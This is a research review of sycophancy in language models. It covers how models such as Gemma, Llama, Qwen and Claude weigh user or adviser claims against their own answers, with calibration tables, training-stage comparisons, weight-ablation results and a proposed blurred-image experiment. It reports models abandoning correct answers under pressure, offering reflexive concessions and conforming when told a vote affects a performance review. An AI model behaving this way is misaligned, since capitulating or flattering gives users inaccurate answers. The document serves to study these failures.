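Gemma was told in the prompt that 50% was random chance, so the 50% adviser's advice was worthless. Yet Gemma usually followed it unless it was more than 77% sure of its own answer. In the regression, this would appear as a constant push, c. The switching point also rose too steeply with the adviser's accuracy, which suggests that b, the weight on the adviser's reliability, was too high relative to a, the weight on Gemma's own reading. A line through the three points in log-odds puts c at about 1.3 and b at about 2.3, both relative to a. This calculation is rough because it uses only three numbers, but it suggests that Gemma both overvalued reliable advice and yielded to worthless advice. Gemma's average calibration error was 9 percentage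 points, but its switching points were 26 to 32 points too high.

The ideal weight may have been even lower than assumed in this comparison. Gemma answered about 75% of these questions correctly, and an adviser trained on the same data would probably share some of its mistakes. Shared errors make an adviser's objections less valuable when the adviser is less accurate than Gemma.

### The opposite bias when a model sees its own answer

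Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. With no advice, seeing its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it had no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people. The increase is close in size to the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they presented an answer as the model's own.

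Gemma wasn't just copying the answer it saw. When the researchers gave it an easy question about which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. It also didn't favour an answer merely because it was in the prompt. When they told Gemma that the answer came from another language model, it changed its mind about equally often whether the answer was shown (33%) or hidden (31%). The bias seems to depend on the model treating the answer as its own.

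Seeing its first answer boosted Gemma's confidence in it. After the researchers subtracted this boost, Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice the ideal weight. But the two biases nearly cancelled when the answer was visible. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. Someone who tested Gemma only in ordinary conversation, where the first answer is visible, might conclude that it weighed advice fairly well and slightly too cautiously. They would miss two large errors in opposite directions, which could stop cancelling if the user objected again or the conversation became long.

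Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed the same two biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured its own answer when that answer was visible, but the researchers couldn't see its token probabilities, so they couldn't test whether it overweighted opposing advice. DeepSeek 7B didn't follow the advice at all. These models are old, and the size of the biases may be quite different in current ones.

### When nobody knows how reliable the user is

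Real users rarely come with an accuracy score. BASIL, the framework by Atwell and colleagues that appeared earlier as a source of definitions, avoids this problem by comparing a model with its own probabilities. The researchers ask the model how likely an outcome X is, how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to X once it has E:

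P\*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

For example, a model might assign X a probability of 0.6, and E a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.4 if it isn't. After learning E, it should assign X a probability of 0.75. An answer of 0.9 would be inconsistent with its own estimates, whether or not X is true.

To measure how much it matters that an opinion is the user's, the researchers ask for this final probability in three ways. One prompt gives no opinion, one says that an unnamed person expects X, and one has the user say that he expects X. If the model answers 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90, the 0.10 difference between the last two answers is the effect of the opinion being the user's. The researchers tested this on predictions of how a conversation would end, moral judgements, and judgements of what is acceptable in different cultures. They found clear shifts towards users'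 opinions. These shifts usually made probabilities less consistent with Bayes' rule in models that already moved too far in response to evidence, but the shifts could accidentally bring the final probability closer to the ideal in models that moved too little.

The comparison with an unnamed person is a good control, but it can't prove that the extra movement is capitulation. The user may know more than a stranger, for example if he took part in the conversation whose ending the model is predicting. He is also the audience for the answer, as Shapira and colleagues point out. And the ideal posterior includes only the evidence E, so a sensible response to a well-informed user would count as an error. For a disputed photograph, the experimenter could adapt the method by asking the model how likely this user would be to say "8" if the digit were an 8, and how likely if it were a 3. The ratio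 of these probabilities is the weight the claim should get by the model's own estimates. If the model's answer shifted further than that ratio warrants, a wrong estimate of the user's reliability couldn't explain the excess.

### What capitulation looks like in the data

One sign of capitulation is giving up an answer that the model has good reason to be sure of. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models four-option questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8%. Switching from an answer held with 90% confidence is justified only if the user's objections are right more than 90% of the time, or more than 96% if the model's remaining doubt is spread evenly over the other three options. However, Lee measured confidence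 with uncalibrated token probabilities, so some of these answers probably deserved less confidence.

Another sign of capitulation is indifference to the user's reliability, which is easier to detect because it doesn't require an exact value of r. A model should move further toward the view of a user who is right 95% of the time than toward that of one who is guessing. Gemma followed accurate advisers much more often than inaccurate ones, so it passed this test. The open models that De Marez and colleagues tested did worse, because one random person's endorsement swayed them more often than a majority's did.

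A model that gives opposing claims more weight than supporting ones is also suspect. If it only overestimated the user's reliability, it would overweight both kinds of claim. Gemma's pattern therefore suggests that it overreacts to disagreement itself. Kumaran and colleagues think training on human approval may have caused this, but they don't consider it ordinary sycophancy, because they would expect sycophancy to make the model overweight supporting claims too.

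Finally, capitulation should make a model less well calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, which found that users' suggestions affected both the accuracy and the calibration of language models. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared calibration error before and after a persuasive message. In the table, a model's confidence is the probability it gave to its whole answer.

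| Calibration error, before → after (points) | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 → 26.4 | 7.3 → 21.6 | 24.1 → 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1 → 33.4 | 12.1 → 24.2 | 34.1 → 49.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2 → 15.5 | 15.0 → 21.1 | 22.4 → 26.2 |

Calibration got worse for every model on all three sets of questions. Llama became overconfident and changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On average, 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose went from a right answer to a wrong one.

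The measure could explain some of this, because a reply that repeats the user's words may have a high probability whether or not it is true. But the models' internal activations still contained information about which answers were right. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to read confidence from Llama's activations, its calibration error after persuasion on TriviaQA was only 2.3 points. A developer might therefore be able to flag a doubtful revision even if the model sounds sure.

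### Why a test needs users who are sometimes right

Most sycophancy tests include only cases where the user is wrong, so a model can get a perfect score by never changing its answer. These tests can show that one model yields more than another, but not how much either should yield.

Suppose a calibrated model answers half its questions with 90% confidence and half with 60%, so it is right 75% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, and users are right 70% of the time. An ideal observer with the same confidence levels keeps its 90% answers and follows the user on the rest, which raises its accuracy to 80%. In a test where every user is wrong, it still follows the user on the 60% answers, because it has no evidence that these users are less reliable. It abandons 40% of its right answers and its accuracy falls to 45%, while a model that ignored users would stay at 75%.

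Its calibration would also look terrible, with an average confidence of 74% and an accuracy of 45%. Worse calibration after a dispute is therefore a sign of capitulation only if the users in the test are right about as often as the model has reason to expect. This makes the results of Zhang and colleagues harder to interpret. Their persuasive messages challenged right and wrong answers alike, so the messages carried no information about which answers were wrong. The models gave them too much weight in that test, but the same behavior might have been less of a mistake with real users.

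Developers who rely on tests in which the user is always wrong may end up with stubborn models. Lee changed Qwen3-4B's internal activations in a direction that separated kept answers from abandoned ones. At one setting, the rate at which the model abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, which such a test would count as a complete success. But the rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy didn't change.

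*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures whether a model abandons right answers when challenged without new information and whether it corrects wrong answers when challenged with relevant evidence. These measurements detect a model that has become unable to learn from evidence, but they omit the most important case for disputed photographs, in which the user offers no argument but is still likely to be right because he can see the actual door.

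### Do changed answers move towards the truth?

A single flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike, as Huang and Zhang point out. Selectivity measures whether a model gives up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) defines it as a difference:

selectivity = share of wrong answers corrected after a correct suggestion − share of right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion

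The difference is zero both for a model that ignores every suggestion and for one that accepts them all, so studies should report both shares as well as the difference. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) uses a ratio instead, dividing the reversal rate for wrong first answers by the rate for right ones.

An ideal observer doesn't get a perfect score on either measure. In the example above, it abandons 40% of its right answers when a user disputes them and corrects 80% of its wrong ones, for a difference of 0.4 and a ratio of 2. It can't do better because some of its right answers are as uncertain as its wrong ones. So a high rate of abandoned right answers shows capitulation only if the rate of corrections is also low.

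*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, September 2026) tested two very small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, by asking trivia questions and then challenging the answers with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or a claim that everyone disagreed. The models changed 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers to wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. The researchers note that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a wrong answer can be corrected in only one way, while a right answer can be changed to many wrong ones. The user also never gave the right answer, so a model that didn't know it could hardly correct itself.

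In November, the same researchers tested eight models with several wordings of each challenge, and the results differed from their earlier ones. The table shows the new results, from *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026).

| Model | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% |
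| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 33.3% |

The two rates were about equal by 7 to 8 billion parameters, although the researchers had predicted that challenges would do more harm than good at every model size. The correction rates are less certain, since each is based on only 120 to 224 replies. These replies also seem to come mostly from questions that a looser first check had marked as correct, so they may include near misses that were unusually easy to fix.

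Equal rates don't mean that challenges are harmless. Lee gives a simple formula for the change in accuracy when a user challenges every answer:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × C − A × K

When a model corrects the same share of its wrong answers as it abandons of its right ones, challenges raise its accuracy only if it was initially wrong more than half the time. A model that is initially right 90% of the time has nine right answers to lose for every wrong one it could fix. For challenges to raise its accuracy, the share of wrong answers it corrects must be more than nine times the share of right answers it abandons.

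Lee also found that selectivity depends heavily on how much a model can write before it gives a final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, although it abandoned more of its right answers (13.6%, up from 8.4%). This may partly explain why other researchers found no benefit. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without content made models give up right answers but didn't repair wrong ones.

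Lee's user objected to every answer in the same words, so the model must have found its mistakes by checking its own work, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with arithmetic. A model that checks its own work well can therefore be highly selective even if it would give a user's claim the wrong weight.

### An experiment with images

An experiment could show whether models defer too much when images are unclear by varying the clarity of the image, the reliability of the user and the direction of the user's claim. A suitable test would use photographs of house numbers that are either 3 or 8, each at five levels of blur. The experimenter should shrink the photographs to the model's input size before blurring them.

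For each photograph, the model would first choose between 3 and 8 without hearing from a user. The experimenter would calibrate the model's probabilities for the two digits separately at each level of blur, because a single correction for all levels could leave the model overconfident on the worst images. In that case, the ideal observer would have stronger evidence than the model did, and a sensible switch to the user's answer would look like capitulation.

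The user would claim "3" on some trials and "8" on others, and the prompt would give his accuracy as 50%, 60%, 80% or 95%. His claims should be right at the stated rate, so that a model isn't penalised for relying on it. He would therefore make only one claim about each photograph in each condition, which means 20 trials per photograph for five levels of blur and four of reliability. Another five trials, one for each level of blur, would repeat the question without a claim, to measure how often the model changes its answer anyway. For 200 photographs, this comes to 5,000 final answers per model, far fewer than Huang and Zhang collected.

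Half the photographs should show a 3 and half an 8, and the experimenter should vary which option the prompt lists first, because models can strongly favor one answer for reasons unrelated to the user. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, GPT-4o-mini reversed 26.7% of its "yes" answers after an expert disagreed, but only 5.3% of its "no" answers.

The regression would include one more term, which lets the push towards the user depend on blur:

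L₁ = a × L₀ + b × s × ln(r/(1 − r)) + c × s + e × s × blur

Because the prompt states r and the claims match it, an ideal observer has e = 0. It would still side with the user more often on blurred photographs, but only because L₀ is closer to zero. The possible results would have different meanings:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| a and b near 1, c and e near 0 | The model updates rationally, and yields more on blurred images because it has less evidence of its own. |
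| b well above 1, e near 0 | The model always gives reliable users too much weight, and blur only makes this change more answers. |
| c above 0, e near 0 | The model always moves towards the user, even if he is guessing. |
| e above 0 | The model moves further towards the user as the image gets worse, although he is no more reliable. |

Trials with a user who is right 50% of the time are especially useful because his claim gives no information at any level of blur. Any shift towards his claim, compared with trials without a claim, is therefore capitulation. The experimenter should measure the shift in log-odds rather than count switched answers, because switches would rise with blur even if the claim moved the log-odds by the same amount at every level.

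A second version could test whether models distinguish private from shared uncertainty. Instead of stating r, the prompt would say either that the user is standing at the door or that he is looking at the same photograph as the model. To find r for the second kind of user, the experimenter would measure how often people read the photographs correctly at each level of blur. A model that distinguished the two cases would give the user's claim less weight as blur increased if he had only the photograph, but the same weight at every level of blur if he was at the door.

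Both versions should run once with the model's first answer visible and once with it hidden, because the two biases in Gemma would otherwise partly cancel. Asking the model to describe the digit before giving its final answer would also help. Islam and colleagues compared models' descriptions of an image with and without pressure from a user. The same comparison here would show whether a claim of "8" changes only the answer or also leads the model to report a closed loop it hadn't mentioned before.

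## Do models treat the user as evidence or as someone to please?

Models seem to treat a user's claim mainly as evidence, and often as stronger evidence than it is, but nobody has ruled out that they also have a trained habit of pleasing people. Suppose a model gives up its reading of a house number when the user disagrees. If it does so only to please the user, a developer could train that habit away without losing anything. But if the model gives too much weight to whatever it reads in a conversation, the same training could make it ignore a user who is standing at the door and can see the number.

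### Two explanations

The older explanation is that training on human approval teaches models to please. Developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, then train the model to write replies like the ones they chose. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial chatbots, and that both people and automated graders often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. Some researchers call sycophancy "social reward hacking" because the model learns to earn good ratings rather than to be right.

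Shapira and colleagues think this explanation overemphasizes the user. Models often revise their answers using information from the conversation, such as a document or a tool's output, and this is generally useful. Shapira and colleagues see factual sycophancy as a case of this in which the model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight.

Both explanations could be true, because the first is about how training shaped the model and the second is about what the model does in a conversation. For example, training on approval might have taught models to give too much weight to what users say. But we would expect different results under each explanation when somebody else makes the claim, or when the user can't see the answer.

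### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added one sentence endorsing a wrong answer, always the one that another model found most plausible. Depending on the prompt, the endorsement came from the user, a friend of the user, an expert, a textbook or several independent sources.

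The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from a credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. A lookup tool's result was especially persuasive, and for most of the models it was nearly as persuasive when the user merely reported it.

In another test, the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When the models changed their answers, they switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin. A model that deferred mainly to please the user would have switched to the user's answer more often.

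These results show that models respond to the quality of a source, but not that they treat the user only as evidence. A model could respond sensibly to experts and still have a fixed tendency to agree with users. Trials with a user who is right only half the time, as in the experiment proposed earlier, could detect that tendency, but Shapira and colleagues stated accuracy only for an independent source.

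The models followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party, which is one sign of a tendency to please the user. However, a user who says "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B" hasn't said that he agrees, so the model may reasonably give this less weight than the user's own belief.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tested four small open models on questions they had already answered wrongly. The researchers gave each model evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference note or, with the words "I think", as the user's own claim. The reference note corrected between 54% and 64% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and the user's version corrected between 40% and 56%. Every model corrected fewer answers when the same information came from the user, which is hard to explain if the models were trying to please the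 user.

As described earlier, Gemma gave too much weight to opposing advice. This also fits the second explanation, because the advice came from another language model and there was no user to please.

### Changing who sees the answer

Shapira and colleagues then kept the user's false claim the same and changed the audience. In one prompt, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, they told it that only a private grader would see the answer. They told it in both prompts that its score depended only on factual correctness.

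The user's claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would see the reply. The researchers also had the models play a game in which one option earned points only if the user received the reply and the other earned a fixed number of points. In half the versions, the better option depended on whether the user would receive the reply.

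The small audience effect counts against the idea that models agree to win approval in the current conversation, because a model that agreed only to please the user should stop when the user can't see the reply.

If a model agrees with users just as often in private, that is only weak evidence against a habit learned from approval. If people could see and rate all the replies that shaped the model during training, training wouldn't have taught it to check whether anyone was watching. Similarly, people often gesture while talking on the phone, although the other person can't see them.

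The instructions also weaken the test. The researchers told the model in both conditions that only correctness counted, which removed a possible reward for pleasing the user even when he could see the answer. In a stronger test, they would tell the model in one condition that the user will rate its reply, and in the other that a grader will check it against the facts.

Models can also please people without changing their answers. When Lee challenged OLMo-2 7B without giving a reason, it opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. The concessions look like habitual politeness, and counting them as deference would greatly overstate how often the model changed its answer.

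### Evidence of normative conformity

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, found that an audience affects how often a model votes with its colleagues. They told a model that it was one of 20 people voting on, for example, whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several colleagues preferred the other. They then varied the social setting and counted how often the model voted with those colleagues.

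| Change to the prompt | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The vote is public instead of secret | 4 of 6 |
| The vote affects a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The model will keep working with these colleagues | 4 of 6 |
| The colleagues have studied the room's colours and lighting | 5 of 6 |

The first three changes give the model no information about which fruit is better, so Bito and colleagues call the extra conformity normative. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public vote but conformed much more when the vote affected its performance review.

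This is good evidence that some models respond to social consequences, but not that they capitulate. Neither fruit was the correct choice, and voting for the one your colleagues want is reasonable. The models may also have been predicting how an employee would behave in such a meeting. The researchers repeated each vote 120 times, but most of the models ran with little or no randomness, so the repeats add less evidence than 120 independent votes would.

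Bito and colleagues' results may differ from those of Shapira and colleagues because the tasks differed. One group asked for a preference and mentioned social consequences, while the other asked for a fact and said that only accuracy counted. But that can't be the whole explanation, because most of the vision-language models that Bellina and colleagues tested conformed more in public even when matching colours, which has a right answer. Those were open models under pressure from a group, and nobody seems to have tested whether current frontier models agree with a user about a fact more often when the user's approval is at stake.

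### Users and sources inside the model

If a model treats the user as just another source of information, it should process the user's claims much as it processes a document's. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested this by comparing two sentences that endorsed the same wrong answer, one attributing it to "the verified source" and the other presenting the user as a domain expert who was "pretty sure".

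The verified source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, and most models followed it more often than they followed the user. To see whether the two cues worked the same way, the researchers measured the average change each cue made to a model's internal activations, which gave a "source direction" and a "user direction". They then removed one direction at a time while the model answered. The table shows how much less often the model gave the wrong answer, in percentage points.

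| Model | Direction removed | When the source endorsed it | When the user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −70 | −17 |
| | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −78 | +8 |
| | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64 | −37 |
| | User | 0 | −34 |

In the first two models, removing a direction mainly affected how the model responded to the cue that direction came from. The effects were less distinct in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did.

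Kumar and Chopra conclude that deference to sources and agreement with users are not interchangeable, so fixing one may not fix the other. But the two directions were very similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. The researchers also derived a similar direction from trivia questions with and without a source's endorsement. When they added it to GPT-OSS while a user repeatedly asserted something false, the model gave in during 91% of conversations, up from 39%. The researchers suggest that the model has a large shared response to any endorsement and a smaller response that depends on who made it.

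That counts against the simplest version of the second explanation, in which the user's identity makes no difference. But it isn't evidence of a wish to please, because a user and a verified source may not be equally reliable, and even an ideal observer would have to keep track of who said what.

Bito and colleagues compared social pressure and information in a similar way in Llama 3.1 70B. In the early layers, making the vote public changed the activations in a different direction from saying that the colleagues in the prompt had studied the room. This is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the two prompts contained different sentences and would probably have produced different activations anyway.

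### When yielding appears in training

If approval training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should rarely be sycophantic before that stage. Pretraining first teaches a model to predict text, supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example replies, and preference training uses people's choices between replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested copies of three open models saved after each stage. The table shows the models' average results on three kinds of test.

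| Sycophantic responses | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer after a rebuttal | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Is too accommodating in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training changed the averages by about three points or less. On factual rebuttals, the test closest to a dispute about an image, the pretrained models yielded the most.

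Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced 30 training paths, each leading from pretraining to a released model, using 741 saved copies of open models from 10 families. They used short moral stories and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so that every copy started from the same answer. They then measured how much more often a copy abandoned that verdict after the user stated the opposite opinion than after a neutral remark.

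Most of the models already yielded to the user's opinion before fine-tuning. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of that opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points over 2,000 steps late in pretraining, when the developers added text containing instructions. Apertus 8B yielded little until fine-tuning, when the effect rose from 10 to 27 points. Between the end of pretraining and release, the effect changed by 11 points in the typical model, rising in some models and falling in others.

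Later training had much more influence than pretraining on which stories a model yielded on. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Hermes 3 abandoned its verdict 12% of the time after a neutral remark and 94% of the time after the opposite opinion. For Meta's own chat model, which started from the same pretrained model, the figures were 49% and 60%. In six released models that Huang and Cai examined closely, the copy saved after preference training predicted very well which stories the final model would yield on, while the pretrained copy predicted this poorly.

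So models can learn to yield without training on approval, although that training may affect when they yield. This doesn't show that they yield because they weigh evidence. Pretraining text contains many conversations in which people yield, some because they were convinced and others to avoid conflict, and a model could learn to imitate both. Fine-tuning may also pass on the effects of approval training indirectly, if the example replies come from chatbots that were trained on approval.

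### Resisting pressure and accepting correction

If a model overweights information in general, it should be hard to make it less sycophantic without also making it less willing to accept corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested for this by measuring how often models adopted an answer from a user and from a credible source. The model had already answered half the questions correctly, and for those the new answer was wrong. For the rest, which it had answered incorrectly, the new answer was right.

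| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most of the credible sources' answers and treated them only slightly differently from a user's unsupported belief. We can't tell from these averages which model updated better. The new answer was right exactly half the time, so a model that always accepted it and one that never did would both be 50% accurate.

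*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in older models. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 98.7% of valid corrections, while the more capable GPT-4o accepted 85.3%. A more capable model should require more evidence to change its answer, so GPT-4o's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it resists correction too much.

The models could also differ because some are surer of their answers, so Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy within each model. They used system prompts that warned only about the user's opinions and, in the open models, adjusted the activations. These methods reduced sycophancy but also made the models less likely to follow credible sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

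### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a cause inside two small open models. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given up a right answer under pressure from a user. For each weight w, one of the billions of numbers that training sets, they estimated how much removing it would discourage those sycophantic replies:

predicted effect = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

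Here ℓ is the model's loss on the sycophantic reply, which is higher when the reply is less likely. They left the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions unchanged, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the weights reduced the share of answers that changed under this kind of pressure from 57.4% to 37.5%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and programming changed little, and the model could still learn new labels from examples in a prompt. But both models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources were correcting a mistake. The table shows how far a claim moved each model towards the suggested answer, in log-odds, before and after the removal.

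| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

Both the useful and the harmful response fell in both models, but the trade-off was much better in Qwen. The useful response fell by 53% in Llama and 25% in Qwen, while the harmful one fell by 35% in Llama and 42% in Qwen.

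The researchers also repeated the search using only cases in which the model had followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights they found matched those from the original search. When they repeated the original search with different examples of sycophancy, 70% to 85% matched. Sycophancy and useful updating therefore seem to share some weights but not all, so it may be possible to separate them.

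They found no consistent evidence that this mechanism also causes a model to overpraise a user's work or validate the user's moral views. A wish to please may explain those behaviours better than it explains yielding on facts.

### Why prompts only move the balance

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measures the same trade-off in 23 open models, using supposed peers instead of a user. Resistance is the share of right answers a model keeps when all the peers give the same wrong answer. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers it replaces when all the peers give the right one.

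They tested five prompts that required an immediate answer and a sixth that asked the model to reason first. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, a prompt from earlier research | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Instruction to change only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
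| Reasoning first, subjects such as mathematics and physics | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reasoning first, subjects that depend on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

Hussain and Nielbo wrote the second prompt to avoid favouring either side, but it reduced receptivity more than it increased resistance. The prompts that demanded an immediate answer mostly changed how readily the model accepted its peers' answers, which signal detection theory calls its criterion. Reasoning can improve the model's sensitivity, its ability to tell when the peers are right, because working out the answer gives it new evidence. Reasoning helped only where the models could complete the working. On a harder set of science questions, it raised resistance by 4.7 points and lowered receptivity by 10.0.

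The experiment's design also partly created the trade-off. Peers looked the same whether they were right or wrong, so a model that couldn't check the answer had no way to tell correct peers from incorrect ones. Real users often provide clues about their reliability.

For example, suppose a model must choose between two possible digits in a house number and is always 80% sure of its reading. Half its users are standing at the door and are right 95% of the time, while the other half are guessing. If the model can't tell them apart, it can reach a receptivity of 66% only by changing its answer after 66% of all objections, which lowers its resistance to 34%. If it changes its answer only for users at the door, its receptivity is still 66%, but its resistance is 91%. Knowing which users are at the door therefore greatly improves the trade-off, without the model seeing the digit any better.

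### Methods that improve both

Giving a model more room to reason is the simplest method that has had some success. Lee found that with a longer reply limit, Qwen3-8B corrected 43.1% of its wrong answers, up from 21.8%, and still abandoned about 13% of its right ones. On a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers, up from 21.3%, and abandoned 3.6% of its right ones in both cases.

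Lee also trained a probe on Qwen3-4B's activations to recognise when the model would correct a wrong answer. The probe helped predict when the model would abandon a right answer too, but only when its replies were short. In short replies, then, both changes may come from a single tendency to change its mind. Some of the trade-off that other researchers report may therefore come from cutting the model's reasoning short. But Lee tested only small models, and reasoning may not help with a blurred digit.

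Training can also improve both, though less reliably. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, researchers trained four models to keep right answers under pressure, to accept evidence when they were wrong, or both. Training models only to resist pressure often backfired. On one set of fact-checking questions, it lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure by 33 points, but it also lowered the rate at which the model accepted valid evidence by about 50 points. As described earlier, simple fine-tuning had a similar effect on vision-language models.

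Training models to yield less and accept evidence more improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. With Llama 3.1 8B on questions about obscure facts, yielding fell by 47 points and acceptance of evidence rose by 14 to 20. Qwen3-8B, which seldom yielded before training, improved on only one of four sets. The researchers also tried to separate the two behaviours by adjusting activations, removing from each behaviour's direction the part it shared with the other. This raised the number of settings that improved acceptance of evidence without increasing yielding from 5 to only 10 out of 36.

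Even successful joint training could teach a model the wrong rule for disputed images. In these examples, the user's unsupported opinion was always wrong and the supporting note was always right, so a model could learn to accept notes and ignore opinions. It would then reject "it's an 8" from someone standing at the door. To prevent this, the training data would need to include both users who offer no argument but are in a position to know and users who are only guessing.
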